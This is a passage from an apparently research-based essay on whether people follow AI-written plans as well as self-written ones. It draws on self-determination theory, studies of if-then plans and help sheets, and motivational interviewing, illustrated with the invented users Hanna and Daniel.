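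Memory can't explain everything that Chi and colleagues found. Their participants felt less committed to the AI's goals within minutes of receiving them, before they could have forgotten much. The poorer recall after two weeks may also be partly a result of inaction, because people who have worked on a goal have had more chances to think about it. To find out how much memory matters, researchers could randomly assign people to finished or user-built plans and send reminders to a random half of each group. If forgetting causes much of the gap in follow-through, the gap should be clearly smaller among the people who get reminders.

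## Does it matter whether the reasons behind a plan are the person's own?

Whether Hanna runs when the reminder goes off at half past five may depend on why she took up running. She may enjoy it, care about her health, or only want to avoid telling a colleague that she has given up. Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, is a widely used account of how such reasons affect behaviour. People who act for their own reasons do seem to stick with their goals better, although the effects in trials are small. But Hanna can have her own reasons for following a plan that someone else wrote, so the theory is a weaker argument against finished plans than it might seem.

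### Pressure, endorsement and enjoyment

According to self-determination theory, people have three basic psychological needs. *A meta-analysis of self-determination theory-informed intervention studies in the health domain* (Ntoumanis, Ng and colleagues, 2020) describes autonomy as a sense of choice about what one does, competence as the ability to bring about the results one wants, and relatedness as feeling accepted by the people around one. Other people can support or frustrate these needs. A doctor who wants a patient to lose weight can support them by offering meaningful choices and acknowledging how the patient sees things. A parent who pressures a child to lose weight, or accepts the child only if the child loses weight, frustrates them.

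The theory also arranges people's reasons for acting on a scale from having none to full enjoyment.

| Type of motivation | Why the person acts | Why Hanna might run |
|---|---|---|
| Amotivation | No intention to act | She doesn't |
| External | Pressure or rewards from others | Her partner keeps nagging her |
| Introjected | Guilt, shame or a wish for approval | She would feel like a failure if she stopped |
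| Identified | The person values the result | She wants a healthier heart |
| Integrated | The activity fits the person's identity and core values | Being active is part of who she is |
| Intrinsic | The person enjoys the activity | She likes running through the park |

Researchers call external and introjected motivation "controlled", and the last three types "autonomous". Internalisation is the process by which an outside reason becomes a person's own. Hanna might start running because her doctor told her to, then come to care about the health benefits herself, and eventually think of herself as a runner. Her motivation would then be autonomous even if she never enjoyed running.

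Autonomy here means endorsing what one does, which is possible while relying on others. Ntoumanis and colleagues give the example of a person who keeps to a difficult regimen of diet and exercise because they understand and endorse its value for their health. That person is acting autonomously even if a doctor designed the whole regimen. Hanna, however, could write her running plan entirely by herself and follow it only out of guilt, without endorsing it. Endorsement also differs from psychological ownership, since she could think of a schedule as her coach's and still fully endorse it.

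A finished plan might even help meet the need for competence, if a sensible schedule makes five kilometres look achievable. Ntoumanis and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis of 184 mostly non-experimental data sets (Ng and colleagues, 2012), in which feeling competent predicted autonomous motivation more strongly than feeling autonomous did (standardised coefficients of 0.35 and 0.13). But an expert-looking plan doesn't reliably make people feel competent. In the experiment by Chi and colleagues, the AI's better-formed goals lowered people's confidence.

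### Goals that fit the person

Sheldon and Elliot (1999), in *Goal striving, need satisfaction, and longitudinal well-being*, applied these ideas to personal goals. They call a goal self-concordant if it is consistent with a person's developing interests and core values. In their model, people put more sustained effort into self-concordant goals and are therefore more likely to reach them, and reaching them also improves well-being more than reaching goals that don't suit the person. The model fitted three longitudinal data sets. One sample was 169 US students followed for three months, according to the World Database of Happiness entry *Sheldon & Elliot (1999)*.

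*Goal Striving, Goal Attainment, and Well-Being* (Smith, Ntoumanis and Duda, 2007), a study of 210 British athletes, found that autonomous reasons for pursuing a goal predicted effort, and that effort predicted attainment. A meta-analysis by Sezer, Riddell and colleagues also linked self-concordant goals to greater effort, attainment and well-being.

All of these results are correlational. A talented runner may enjoy running, train harder and reach more goals, all because of the talent. People may also pick goals they already expect to reach and then find it easy to say that the goals reflect their values.

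Early studies measured self-concordance by subtracting a person's ratings of controlled reasons from their ratings of autonomous ones, which can hide large differences between people. On a seven-point scale, a person who rates autonomous reasons at 6 and controlled reasons at 5 gets a score of 1. So does someone who rates them at 2 and 1, although that person has much weaker reasons of both kinds. Many researchers now analyse the two ratings separately.

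### Reasons for the plan as well as the goal

Hanna may want to run five kilometres for her own reasons and still dislike the plan for getting there. *Owning the plan* (Holding, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) examined whether motivation for a plan matters as well as motivation for the goal. At the start of a semester, 379 university students listed three personal goals and rated their reasons for pursuing them. They wrote an if-then plan for one goal immediately and for another halfway through the semester. At the end, they rated from 0 to 100 how far they were following each plan because it was "fun and interesting" and because it was "meaningful and important to me". They also reported how often they had used the plan when they met obstacles and how much progress they had made.

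The students had all written their own plans, but their ratings of these reasons averaged only 56 out of 100 and varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22. Writing a plan evidently doesn't guarantee that a person will endorse it.

Students who endorsed their plans more also reported slightly more progress, with a correlation of 0.16 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Plan motivation still predicted progress after the researchers accounted for students' initial motivation for the goal, but it explained only another 2% of the variation in progress. How often students used the plan explained a further 18%. Frequent use was more strongly linked to progress among students who endorsed their plans, and these students also felt less torn about abandoning the goal.

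These results are correlational too, and Holding and colleagues acknowledge that using a plan may have made students like it more. The timing of the questions is also a problem, because students rated their goal motivation at the start but their plan motivation at the end, when they already knew how things had gone. When they rated their goal motivation again at the end, its correlation with progress was 0.26, compared with 0.10 for the initial rating.

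The published correlations allow a rough check of what would happen if both ratings came from the end of the semester. The correlation between the two kinds of motivation at that point was 0.38. Among students with equal goal motivation, the expected difference in progress for each standard deviation of plan motivation is then

(0.16 − 0.26 × 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38²) ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is about half of the 0.15 that Holding and colleagues report, and too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The check may be too strict, because a plan that students liked could have strengthened their motivation for the goal. Still, the evidence that plan motivation adds much beyond goal motivation is weak.

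Holding and colleagues also describe an experiment by Koestner and colleagues (2006) that provides some causal evidence. All participants received instructions for making if-then plans. One version acknowledged their perspective and emphasised choice, while the other used pressuring language and conveyed perfectionist standards. People made more progress with the supportive version. The comparison can't separate the benefit of support from the harm of pressure. Most assistants are already polite, so making one still more supportive might achieve less.

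Holding and colleagues suggest fitting plans to people's preferences. Someone who is at their best in the evening might avoid a plan that starts with an early alarm, and a sociable person might include a friend. An assistant can write such a plan for a user, but only if it knows these things about them.

### Enjoyment and importance

Some of a person's own reasons may also work better than others. In *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach (2025) asked 2,000 US adults about their New Year's resolutions and surveyed them again three times over the year. Participants rated how enjoyable and engaging each resolution was to pursue, and how useful, important and life-changing it was.

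People rated importance higher than enjoyment (6.27 and 5.41 on a seven-point scale), but only enjoyment predicted how well they said they had stuck to the resolution by the next survey. The standardised coefficients for enjoyment were 0.22, 0.10 and 0.08 over the three intervals between surveys, while those for importance were all close to zero. Only 577 people completed all four surveys. A study of 267 people in China found a similar pattern one month after they made their resolutions, with coefficients of 0.31 for enjoyment and 0.05 for importance.

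Another study used step counts from the phones of 439 people who wanted to walk more. Those whose enjoyment of walking was one standard deviation above average took about 1,250 more steps a day. However, the counts covered the two weeks before people rated their enjoyment, so they may have come to enjoy walking because they did a lot of it.

Only the last of the four studies was an experiment. Woolley and colleagues had people download an app that rates the health effects of food and cosmetics, and described it either as a fun new game or as a source of useful and important information. Over the next 24 hours, those given the game description scanned an average of 11.6 products, and the others scanned 9.2 (*d* = 0.21, with 763 people in the analysis). This shows that emphasising enjoyment can get people to do more of an activity, at least for a day and with an app that takes seconds to use.

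The findings on importance are a problem for the idea that endorsing a plan is enough. In self-determination theory, doing something because one values the result counts as autonomous, just as doing it for fun does. Importance may have been the weaker predictor because nearly everyone rated their resolution as very important, so the ratings varied little. But enjoyment remained the better predictor in the Chinese sample after the researchers equalised the variation in the two ratings. Another possible explanation is that the questions didn't ask why the resolution was important. A resolution to lose weight, for example, can feel important because of what other people say.

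Importance seems to matter more earlier, when people choose which goals to set. When Woolley and colleagues asked people about 20 common resolutions, importance predicted which ones they would set much better than enjoyment did. People also underestimate how much enjoyment helps them keep to a goal. Participants answered three questions about what would better predict whether someone kept to a healthy-eating goal, and they chose the answer related to enjoyment only 1.3 times on average.

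A user who asks for a plan may therefore talk about health and forget to mention what they enjoy, so the assistant could ask. A pleasant route or a running partner may help Hanna more than another paragraph on the benefits of exercise.

### Can other people strengthen these reasons?

Ntoumanis and colleagues, who include Deci and Ryan, pooled 73 studies of programmes based on self-determination theory, with 30,088 participants. The programmes helped people exercise, eat better, stop smoking or manage an illness. They improved health behaviour by *g* = 0.45 at the end of the programme and by 0.28 at the last follow-up. However, 15 of the studies were not fully randomised, and such studies found larger effects on behaviour. Small studies also tended to find larger effects, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished.

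*Self-determination theory interventions for health behavior change* (Sheeran, Wright and colleagues, 2020) included only randomised trials. Across 65 tests, the average effect on behaviour was *d* = 0.23, or at least 0.15 after correcting for bias. With a *d* of 0.15, a random person from the programme would do better than a random person from the comparison group about 54% of the time. Effects of this size can be worthwhile for a problem as common as physical inactivity, but they don't close most of the gap between what people intend and what they do.

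It is less clear why the programmes work. Sheeran and colleagues found that autonomous motivation and perceived competence accounted for some of the effect on behaviour. In Ntoumanis and colleagues' analysis, programmes that raised autonomous motivation more also changed behaviour more, but this relationship was statistically significant only with one unusual study excluded. Autonomous motivation is also hard to increase. The programmes raised it by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the AI coach that Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné tested did not raise self-concordance.

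Ntoumanis and colleagues also looked for the techniques that made a programme more effective. Programmes that offered choices, gave a rationale or helped people develop a plan did not change behaviour detectably more than programmes that didn't. Of the 17 supportive techniques, only expressing confidence that the person could succeed was significantly linked to more behaviour change, and only at follow-up. The programmes differed in many other ways and typically combined several techniques, so a helpful technique could easily have gone undetected. The pooled results also compare more supportive help with less supportive help, so they provide little evidence on whether people do better with plans they built themselves.

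### Assigned goals that come with reasons

Research on goal setting at work gives surprisingly little support for the idea that people do better with goals they help to set than with goals assigned to them, as we would expect if having one's own reasons matters. Gary Latham concluded from his experiments that participation made no substantial difference to commitment or performance, while Miriam Erez concluded from hers that it did. They resolved much of the dispute through joint experiments, published in 1988, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator. Christopher Castille recounts the collaboration in *It Was Science at Its Best*, a column for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology.

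Latham and Erez first compared their procedures to find out why their results differed. Perhaps Latham's tasks had seemed more important to participants, or Erez's group discussions had affected the results. Some of Erez's participants had also set their own goals before being given new ones, which might have annoyed them. Culture might also have played a role, since Erez worked in Israel and Latham in North America.

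The last difference was in the instructions. Latham's experimenters thanked people for taking part, explained who had commissioned the work, and described the goal as "difficult but attainable". Erez's experimenters simply asked people to reach a certain score in a set number of minutes.

After four experiments, the researchers agreed that assigned goals led to as much commitment and as good performance as jointly set ones if the experimenter "sold" the assigned goals. Most of the other differences had little effect, or affected commitment but not performance, so the experimenter's instructions were the most likely explanation for the conflicting results.

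Commitment could change without any change in performance, which also matters for AI-written goals. Chi and colleagues found a much larger effect on commitment than on action, so people may follow a plan better than a low commitment rating just after receiving it suggests.

In the experiments with Latham and Erez, people had already agreed to do the task, and the experimenter only decided how much they should try to achieve. Hanna's situation is similar, since she has already chosen to run five kilometres and wants help with the details. In the experiment by Chi and colleagues, by contrast, the AI also chose the aims, and the format of its goals left little room for reasons.

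If giving reasons worked as well for running plans as it did for assigned goals, Hanna would carry out as much of a well-explained finished plan as of her own. In the earlier example, she would then get the full 30% more benefit from the assistant's plan. It would hardly matter who wrote the plan, and the assistant should concentrate on making it good.

The result may not carry over so neatly. Erez assigned scores to reach within minutes, with a researcher waiting for the result, whereas Hanna has to run for eight weeks with nobody watching. Holding and colleagues note that controlled motivation can be as intense as autonomous motivation at first and that the difference shows up over time, so an experiment that lasts minutes could miss it. Latham's instructions also combined courtesy, context and encouragement, so it is hard to know whether the reasons themselves produced the effect. The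 same words might have less influence coming from an assistant, which users can ignore without disappointing anyone.

Even so, an assistant that writes a finished plan has good reason to explain it. In the meta-analysis by Ntoumanis and colleagues, programmes that gave people a meaningful rationale increased their sense of autonomy more than other programmes did, once the researchers removed outlying studies. This comparison does not prove that the rationale caused the difference, and there was no clear benefit for behaviour. More practically, reasons also help people correct a plan.

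Suppose the assistant tells Hanna that it chose Monday, Wednesday and Friday to give her at least one day of rest between runs, and that it assumed she was free on all three evenings. She can see that the assumption is wrong for Wednesday, and that moving that run to Thursday would leave her running two days in a row. Any three weekday evenings without Wednesday would include two in a row, so she might choose Monday, Thursday and Saturday. If she had received only the schedule, she might have moved the run to Thursday and lost the rest day, or kept it on Wednesday and missed it most weeks.

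An explanation helps in this way only if it gives the actual grounds for the plan and Hanna is free to disagree with them. The assistant could also sell the plan by telling her that serious runners never skip a session, or that she will hate herself if she gives up. That might get her out on the first Monday, but she would be running because she felt guilty, and self-determination theory predicts that she would find it harder to keep going.

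## Do if-then plans work when someone else writes them?

An if-then plan, which psychologists also call an implementation intention, has the form "if X happens, then I will do Y". Researchers have often supplied the wording, so these plans are a useful test of whether people follow plans they didn't write. People do act on them, and the few studies that compare supplied plans with self-written ones have found no clear difference. But that evidence is thin, and a supplied plan can still depend on a situation that rarely occurs in the person's life.

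### How an if-then plan works

According to Bieleke and colleagues, making an if-then plan helps people notice and remember the cue, which draws their attention even when this distracts them from another task. The plan also links the cue to the action in memory, so people can start with little deliberation once the cue appears.

With an if-then plan, Hanna has already decided to run, so on Monday she only needs to recognise the moment she planned for. Otherwise, she has to notice that she has a free evening, remember that she meant to run, and decide to do it now instead of tomorrow.

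*Implementation Intentions* (Chou, 2026), a guide for product designers, describes experiments from 2001 that tested whether acting on an if-then plan takes much attention. People with an if-then plan responded to their cue faster than people who only had the goal, even while busy with a demanding second task, and they did no worse on that task. This would help someone who leaves work thinking about work. But responding to a cue in an experiment takes only a moment. The plan can get Hanna into her running shoes, but she still has to run for half an hour.

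A weak version of her plan would be "If I have time after work, then I will try to be more active." Hanna would have to judge whether she has time, and after a tiring day she would probably decide that she doesn't. "Be more active" also doesn't specify what to do first.

A stronger version would be "If I shut down my computer on Monday or Thursday, then I will change into my running clothes and walk to the park." She can hardly miss the cue, and she can start immediately. The cue also works when she finishes late. If a meeting lasts until half past six, a plan to run at six o'clock has already failed, but she still has to shut down her computer.

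The cue can be an obstacle as well as an opportunity, and the response can be a thought or a feeling. Hanna might add: "If I feel too tired to run, then I will walk to the park and decide there."

Such a plan could make people carry on when they should stop. Bieleke and colleagues describe three experiments in which 240 students had to pick a matching card as quickly as possible. Choosing the first card to appear was fastest but had an unpleasant consequence. When the consequence was a burst of noise, students with only a goal gradually chose that card less often (from 74% of the time to 60%), while students with an if-then plan hardly changed (72% to 70%). When the card cost them money, both groups chose it less often, with the rate falling from 72% to 31% among those with an if-then plan. So an if-then plan might get Hanna out in light rain without making her run on an injured knee.

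### How much do these plans help?

Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) pooled 94 tests of if-then plans in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025) analysed 642 tests in *The when and how of planning* and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or a behaviour.

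The lowest of these figures is for behaviour, which Chou reports came from 301 tests. With a *d* of 0.27, a randomly chosen person with an if-then plan would do better than a randomly chosen person without one about 58% of the time, compared with 68% for the older figure of 0.65.

The true effect may be smaller still, because weak results often go unpublished. The Behavioral Scientist's glossary entry *Implementation Intentions* gives the overall average as 0.36 and reports two corrections for this. One barely changed the average (0.35), while the other reduced it to 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.22. Both corrections pool all outcomes, so neither gives a figure for behaviour alone.

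Plans in a true if-then format had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.29 for other formats. Plans that people had rehearsed at least once had an effect of 0.45, compared with 0.33 for plans they hadn't. Effects were also larger among people who were highly motivated to reach the goal. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the results. Still, they suggest that an assistant should pay attention to how a plan is worded and whether the user rehearses it, no matter who wrote the plan.

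### Weak results outside the laboratory

If-then plans have often had disappointing effects when researchers tried them on complicated habits in ordinary life. De Vet, Oenema and colleagues (2009), in *Should implementation intentions interventions be implemented in obesity prevention*, asked 709 Dutch adults to be physically active for at least two more hours a week. A control group received only this request. A second group also planned when, where and for how long they would walk. Two more groups planned activities they chose themselves, and one of these groups planned again after two weeks and after three months. Over six months, the groups that made plans did not become more active than the control group.

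Part of this result is weak evidence about planning, because the main questionnaire counted activity at work and at home. Participants reported an average of 2,766 minutes a week, with a standard deviation of 1,149, so two extra hours would be only about 0.1 standard deviations. The trial could easily have missed that difference even if everyone with a plan had managed the extra two hours and nobody else had. The walking figures are more informative, because people walked for only about two hours a week to begin with. After two weeks, the group that had planned its walks had increased its reported walking by 18 minutes, and the control group by 30.

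De Vet and colleagues did find a benefit among people with strong intentions in the group that was due to repeat its plans. But they measured it after two weeks, when that group had planned only once. Another group had done exactly the same thing by then and showed no such benefit, so the finding may well be due to chance.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the overall result. The request to be more active may have been enough for many people, and some in the control group may have made plans without being told to. Participants also planned how to start but not what to do about bad weather or tiredness. They wrote their plans without guidance, and nobody checked the quality. A plan like "I will go running when the weather is nice" doesn't specify a day, time or place.

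Large trials with simpler goals have produced mixed results. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, callers asked registered Democrats whether they intended to vote, when they would go, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. According to The Behavioral Scientist, the experiment covered 287,228 people, and turnout was 43.8% among those assigned to these calls and 42.9% among those who got no call. Many people never answered the phone, but among those who did, the calls raised turnout by an estimated 4.1 percentage points. Some of that increase may be due to the reminder rather than the plan.

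Planning had a far larger effect in a much smaller trial of 114 women at an English medical practice. Of those who planned how they would make an appointment for cervical screening, 92% attended, compared with 69% of the others. These women were already keen to go and needed to do it only once. *The limits of simple implementation intentions*, a paper on plans to exercise, describes strong evidence that planning helps with one-time actions but little comparable evidence for other actions. This makes sense if people fail at one-time actions mainly because they forget or put them off. Hanna's plan has to work every week, including when she doesn't feel like following it.

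*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) pooled 24 studies of a method in which people imagine reaching a goal, identify an obstacle, and write an if-then plan for it. The average effect was *g* = 0.34. But in the two largest studies, which had 9,619 and 4,290 participants including the control groups, the effects on online course completion were only 0.09 and 0.06. Participants using the method chose their own obstacles and responses, so writing a plan oneself doesn't guarantee much follow-through.

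### Supplied plans and self-written plans

Wang and colleagues note that in most studies of if-then plans, the researchers provide the content. In the card experiments, for example, the students received a complete sentence about which key to press when they saw a certain card. So much of the evidence that if-then plans work comes from plans that someone else wrote. Few studies have directly examined whether people's own plans would work better.

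The most relevant trial is by the psychologist Christopher Armitage, published in *Health Psychology* in 2009. It divided 248 people into four groups and compared the experimenter's if-then plans for drinking less with plans people wrote themselves. Chou reports that both kinds of plan reduced drinking, with no significant difference between them.

This is encouraging for supplied plans, but it doesn't show that the two kinds are equally good. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 62 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.35 standard deviations. That is larger than the average effect of if-then plans on behaviour (0.27), so people's own plans could have worked quite a bit better or worse than supplied ones without the trial detecting it.

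Research on children suggests something similar. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) pooled 52 comparisons and found an average effect of *g* = 0.31. Experimenters wrote the plans in 33 comparisons, children wrote their own in 14, and children chose from examples in 5. Supplied plans tended to do better in one analysis, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

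Supplied plans may have been easier to get right in this research, because most of the comparisons came from laboratory tasks. One experiment gave children the plan "If I hear a tone, I will not press any key!" and then played them tones. An experimenter who designs the task knows which cue will appear and which response will help. An assistant writing a plan for Hanna doesn't know basic facts about her week, such as that she works late on Wednesdays.

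The Dutch trial also allows a partial comparison, because it assigned one group an activity (walking) and let others pick their own. The groups did about equally well. De Vet and colleagues had expected the assigned activity to work better, partly because a small meta-analysis had found larger effects of if-then plans for assigned goals than for goals people set themselves. But people in all the groups chose their own times and places, and planning had no detectable effect in this trial, so there was little benefit that the choice of activity could have changed. According to Chou, the analysis of 642 tests found no advantage for plans built around cues people had chosen themselves.

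This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Chi and colleagues, in which people acted less on goals that an AI had written. One possible explanation is that an if-then plan is less intrusive than a new goal, because it only adds a sentence to something the person has already agreed to do.

### Finding a strategy or receiving one

*Copy-Paste Prompts* (Mehr, Geiser and colleagues, 2020) did find that people fared better when they looked for a strategy to copy than when they were given one. The experiment analysed results from 1,028 people, recruited online, who wanted to exercise more. One group had two days to learn how people they knew got themselves to exercise, and then chose a strategy to copy. A second group waited two days and received a strategy that someone else had found in this way, such as allowing yourself 15 minutes on social media for every hour of exercise. A third group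 received nothing. Everyone described how they would try to exercise more in the coming week.

A week later, people who had found their own strategy reported 32.5 more minutes of exercise (roughly 0.2 standard deviations) than people who had received one, after adjusting for age, gender and earlier exercise. They reported 55.8 more minutes than the group that received nothing.

Dropout was 11.4% among people who looked for a strategy, 17.9% among those who received one, and 19.9% in the third group. Mehr and colleagues argue that this uneven dropout makes their result more convincing, because the least motivated people usually leave first and the comparison groups lost more of them. That is plausible but hard to verify. Still, uneven dropout alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A rough calculation suggests that the extra people who left the second group would have had to exercise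 for about 11 hours a week, when the average in that group was under four.

The self-reports are a bigger concern, because people who had spent two days looking for a strategy may have felt they ought to report some success. Only 12% of participants sent in their step counts, and those counts did not differ significantly between the groups.

It is also unclear which part of the search helped. The group that looked for a strategy found it more useful and felt more committed to it, but they also spent more time with people who exercise. The second group got strategies picked at random, and an assistant that asked Hanna a few questions first could presumably choose a better one.

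The people in the more successful group also got their strategies from other people, in their case acquaintances, but they decided for themselves which idea would suit them. The experiment therefore supports letting people search and choose, but provides little evidence about whether they need to write anything. Hanna might get much of the same benefit by asking a colleague who runs how she makes time for it.

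### Ready-made cues and actions

A volitional help sheet lets people assemble a plan from parts that someone else wrote. One side lists situations in which people tend to give in, and the other lists possible responses. People draw lines between the situations and responses that apply to them. On a sheet for runners, someone might connect "if a meeting runs late" with "then I will run a shorter route". A sheet with ten situations and ten responses allows 100 different pairs, so two people can make different plans from the same sheet.

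Bieleke and colleagues describe an experiment by Epton and Armitage (2017) that isolates the effect of drawing lines between situations and responses. The experiment gave 133 British office workers help sheets about exercise. Some connected situations to responses, while others got the same lists and only ticked the items most relevant to them. Two months later, physical activity had increased among those who drew lines and decreased among those who ticked items. Both groups had seen the same suggestions, so reading them evidently wasn't enough. Another version of the sheet replaced the ten situations with a single general one, being tempted not to exercise, and worked about as well.

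At first sight, help sheets seem to reduce drinking more than ordinary if-then plans do. *The effect of forming implementation intentions on alcohol consumption* (Cooke, McEwan and Norman, 2022) pooled 16 studies and found that if-then plans reduced weekly drinking by an average of 0.14 standard deviations and had no effect on heavy drinking sessions. Weekly drinking fell by 0.34 standard deviations with help sheets and 0.07 with ordinary if-then plans.

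But only four samples used help sheets, and three of those came from the general public, while 18 of the 19 samples with ordinary plans were university students. Plans of any kind had almost no effect on students (0.04) but had a larger effect on the general public (0.38). So the apparent advantage of help sheets could be entirely due to who used them. *A Volitional Help Sheet to Reduce Alcohol Consumption in the General Population* (2012) directly compared help sheets with self-written plans, but its 69 participants were spread over four groups, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

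Help sheets still have a practical advantage over choosing between complete schedules. Hanna has to think about which obstacles she actually meets, but she doesn't have to accept a whole schedule or come up with responses from scratch.

### What people write without help

The case for letting users write their own plans is weaker if those plans are poor. In *Implementation intentions as an acceptable health behaviour change strategy*, van den Bekerom, van Gestel and colleagues (2026) asked 15 adults in disadvantaged neighbourhoods of The Hague to follow written instructions for making an if-then health plan and to say aloud what they were thinking.

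Participants liked the task and generally found it easy, but most asked for or received help from the interviewer, and many plans were still unclear. One read "08:00 breakfast, 13:00 fruit, 18:00 dinner". In another, the participant wrote that if they were tired, "then I still want to eat healthily", which repeats the goal without naming an action. When told to write out their plan again, participants generally wrote something different. Rehearsing a plan is unlikely to strengthen the link between a cue and an action if the plan keeps changing.

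This was a small study of people whose circumstances make planning harder, and it didn't follow them to see what they did. Other groups may write better plans, though De Vet and colleagues also suspected that people wrote poor plans in their trial, where two thirds of the participants were highly educated. Sometimes people don't write a plan at all. Cooke and colleagues left out two studies because fewer than 20% of the participants made a plan to avoid binge drinking when asked.

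An assistant can't count on users to notice when their plans are unclear. Someone who thinks a plan is easy to write and is pleased with the result has no obvious reason to ask whether it could be clearer.

But more detail isn't always better. Cooke and colleagues describe a study by Fleig and colleagues of patients who wanted to exercise more. The patients were less likely to carry out their plans when they had described the activity more specifically, perhaps because this left them less room to adapt. Hanna may do best with a precise cue and a fairly loose action. If she plans to run five laps of the park, she may stay at home on an evening when she only has the energy for two.

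Help from another person might make plans more effective. De Vet and colleagues describe a 2006 trial by Luszczynska with people recovering from heart attacks. An interviewer asked patients for more details of their plans, such as the type of exercise and the exact time, and gave supportive feedback. The patients also learned how to adapt their plans. They then used planning more in daily life, and this increased their physical activity six months later. The trial tested planning and support together, so it can't show how much the interviewer's help added.

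In the meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, the effect was 0.47 when people made their plans with an experimenter and 0.28 when they worked from a document or website. But the studies again differed in other ways, as 11 of the 16 with an experimenter relied entirely on self-reports, compared with 4 of the 8 without one. Participants may overstate their progress to please someone they have met. Among the 14 comparisons in which children wrote their own plans, Breitwieser and Reinelt found no significant benefit from an experimenter's help. So there is better evidence that unaided plans are often badly formed than that assistance leads to more action.

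### Which parts someone else can supply

The if-then format is probably the safest thing for an assistant to supply, because it requires no knowledge of the person's life and plans in this format seem to work better. If Hanna says she wants to run after work on Mondays, an assistant can turn this into a sentence with a clear cue and a first step, and suggest that she repeat it to herself a few times. She loses nothing by having the assistant write the sentence, as long as it still says what she meant.

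It is also fairly safe for an assistant to suggest possible obstacles and responses, as long as the user decides which ones apply. Hanna may not think of rain when she makes her plan on a sunny Sunday, and a list would remind her. The assistant can suggest the activity too, although the research on New Year's resolutions is a reason to check whether she would enjoy it.

The cue is the riskiest part to supply because it depends on facts the assistant may not have. In the invented trial from the beginning, people planned twelve runs over four weeks and the standard deviation was four runs, so an effect of 0.27, the average for behaviour, would be worth about one extra run. A plan that has Hanna running at six o'clock on Wednesdays puts four of her twelve runs at risk, however well it is worded. Asking which evenings she is usually free could matter more than everything else the assistant does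 to improve the plan.

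## How should an assistant help someone who has not decided to change?

If-then plans work best for people who already want to reach a goal, as Hanna does. Other people ask an assistant for help while still unsure whether they want to change. Motivational interviewing is a counselling style for people in this position. The counsellor draws out the person's own reasons for change and leaves planning until later. An assistant can borrow a lot from this method, but it hasn't reliably outperformed ordinary advice in trials, and most research on AI versions is at an early stage.

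Suppose Daniel tells an assistant that he should probably drink less, but that a few beers are the only thing that helps him relax after work. He is ambivalent, meaning that he has reasons both to change and not to. As ambivalent people move towards one choice, they start to see more attractions in the other, according to *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, a study of counsellors trained in motivational interviewing. If the assistant argues for change by telling Daniel to stop drinking on weekdays, he may well respond with reasons not to, such as his stressful job and the fact that all his friends drink. *Behavior change* (2026), a review of theories for clinicians, adds that well-meant advice can feel like an attack on people's freedom to choose if it ignores their mixed feelings.

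Daniel's objections matter because he may convince himself by voicing them. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes a central hypothesis of motivational interviewing, that people tend to believe what they hear themselves say. A plan offered too early could therefore leave Daniel more attached to his beers than before he asked. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) also warn that premature planning can drive people away from change. They report that more than half of all smokers are ambivalent about smoking, so people like Daniel are common.

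### How motivational interviewing works

The psychologist William Miller first described the method in 1983, after working with problem drinkers, and developed it with Stephen Rollnick. *Motivational Interviewing for Workers with Disabling Musculoskeletal Disorders* summarises the four processes in their account. In engaging, the counsellor and the client build a working relationship. In focusing, they settle on what to talk about, which for Daniel might be his drinking or the stress behind it. In evoking, the counsellor gets the client to voice their own arguments for change. Planning comes last, when the client commits to a change and works out specific steps.

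Counsellors rely on open questions, reflections and affirmations throughout. An open question, such as "What do you like about having a beer after work?", can't be answered with yes or no. A simple reflection restates what the client said in other words, and a complex one links it to something else the client has mentioned or implied. An affirmation recognises something the client has done well.

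The counsellor listens for two kinds of statement from the client. Change talk favours change ("I'd sleep better"), and sustain talk favours staying the same ("I'd be bored without it"). Ambivalent people use both, often in the same sentence. The counsellor tries to draw out more change talk and avoids provoking sustain talk, but doesn't argue when the client voices it.

Miller and Rollnick warn counsellors about the "righting reflex", the urge to fix a problem as soon as someone describes it. Language models show a similar tendency. When Ali and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to counsel smokers, it wrote long messages, turned to smoking too quickly, and sometimes made assumptions about how much the person smoked. The clinicians on the team had the prompt changed to correct each of these problems and added instructions on when to start planning.

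### Two replies to Daniel

The table compares a reply that hands Daniel a plan with one that follows the method.

| Reply | Sentence | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Drinking less will help you sleep and save you money." | Makes the case for change, which leaves Daniel to make the case against |
| Plan | "From Monday, have no alcohol on weekdays and at most two beers on Saturday." | Sets a target and a starting date before he has decided to change |
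| Plan | "If you want a beer when you get home, go for a walk instead." | Solves a problem he hasn't agreed to solve |
| Motivational interviewing | "The beers help you switch off, and you've also begun to wonder whether it's too much." | Reflects both sides, and ends on the doubt so that he is more likely to take it up |
| Motivational interviewing | "What makes you think you should drink less?" | Asks an open question that invites reasons for change in his own words |
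| Motivational interviewing | "Whether you change anything is up to you." | Leaves the decision with him, so he has less to push back against |

The plan is quite good by the standards of the last section because it has a clear cue and a simple action. It would suit someone who had already decided to cut down. Daniel might welcome it, since some people say "probably" out of politeness or embarrassment even when they have made up their minds. By sending the second reply, the assistant would find out whether he has decided, with only one more message.

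The second reply leans towards change, however, because it asks why Daniel might drink less but not why he might carry on. That seems reasonable for drinking, which he raised as a problem himself. If he were deciding whether to leave his job or have a child, exploring only one side would push him towards a choice the assistant has no good grounds to prefer. Miller and Rollnick advise counsellors to explore both sides evenly in such cases.

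### Giving information and advice

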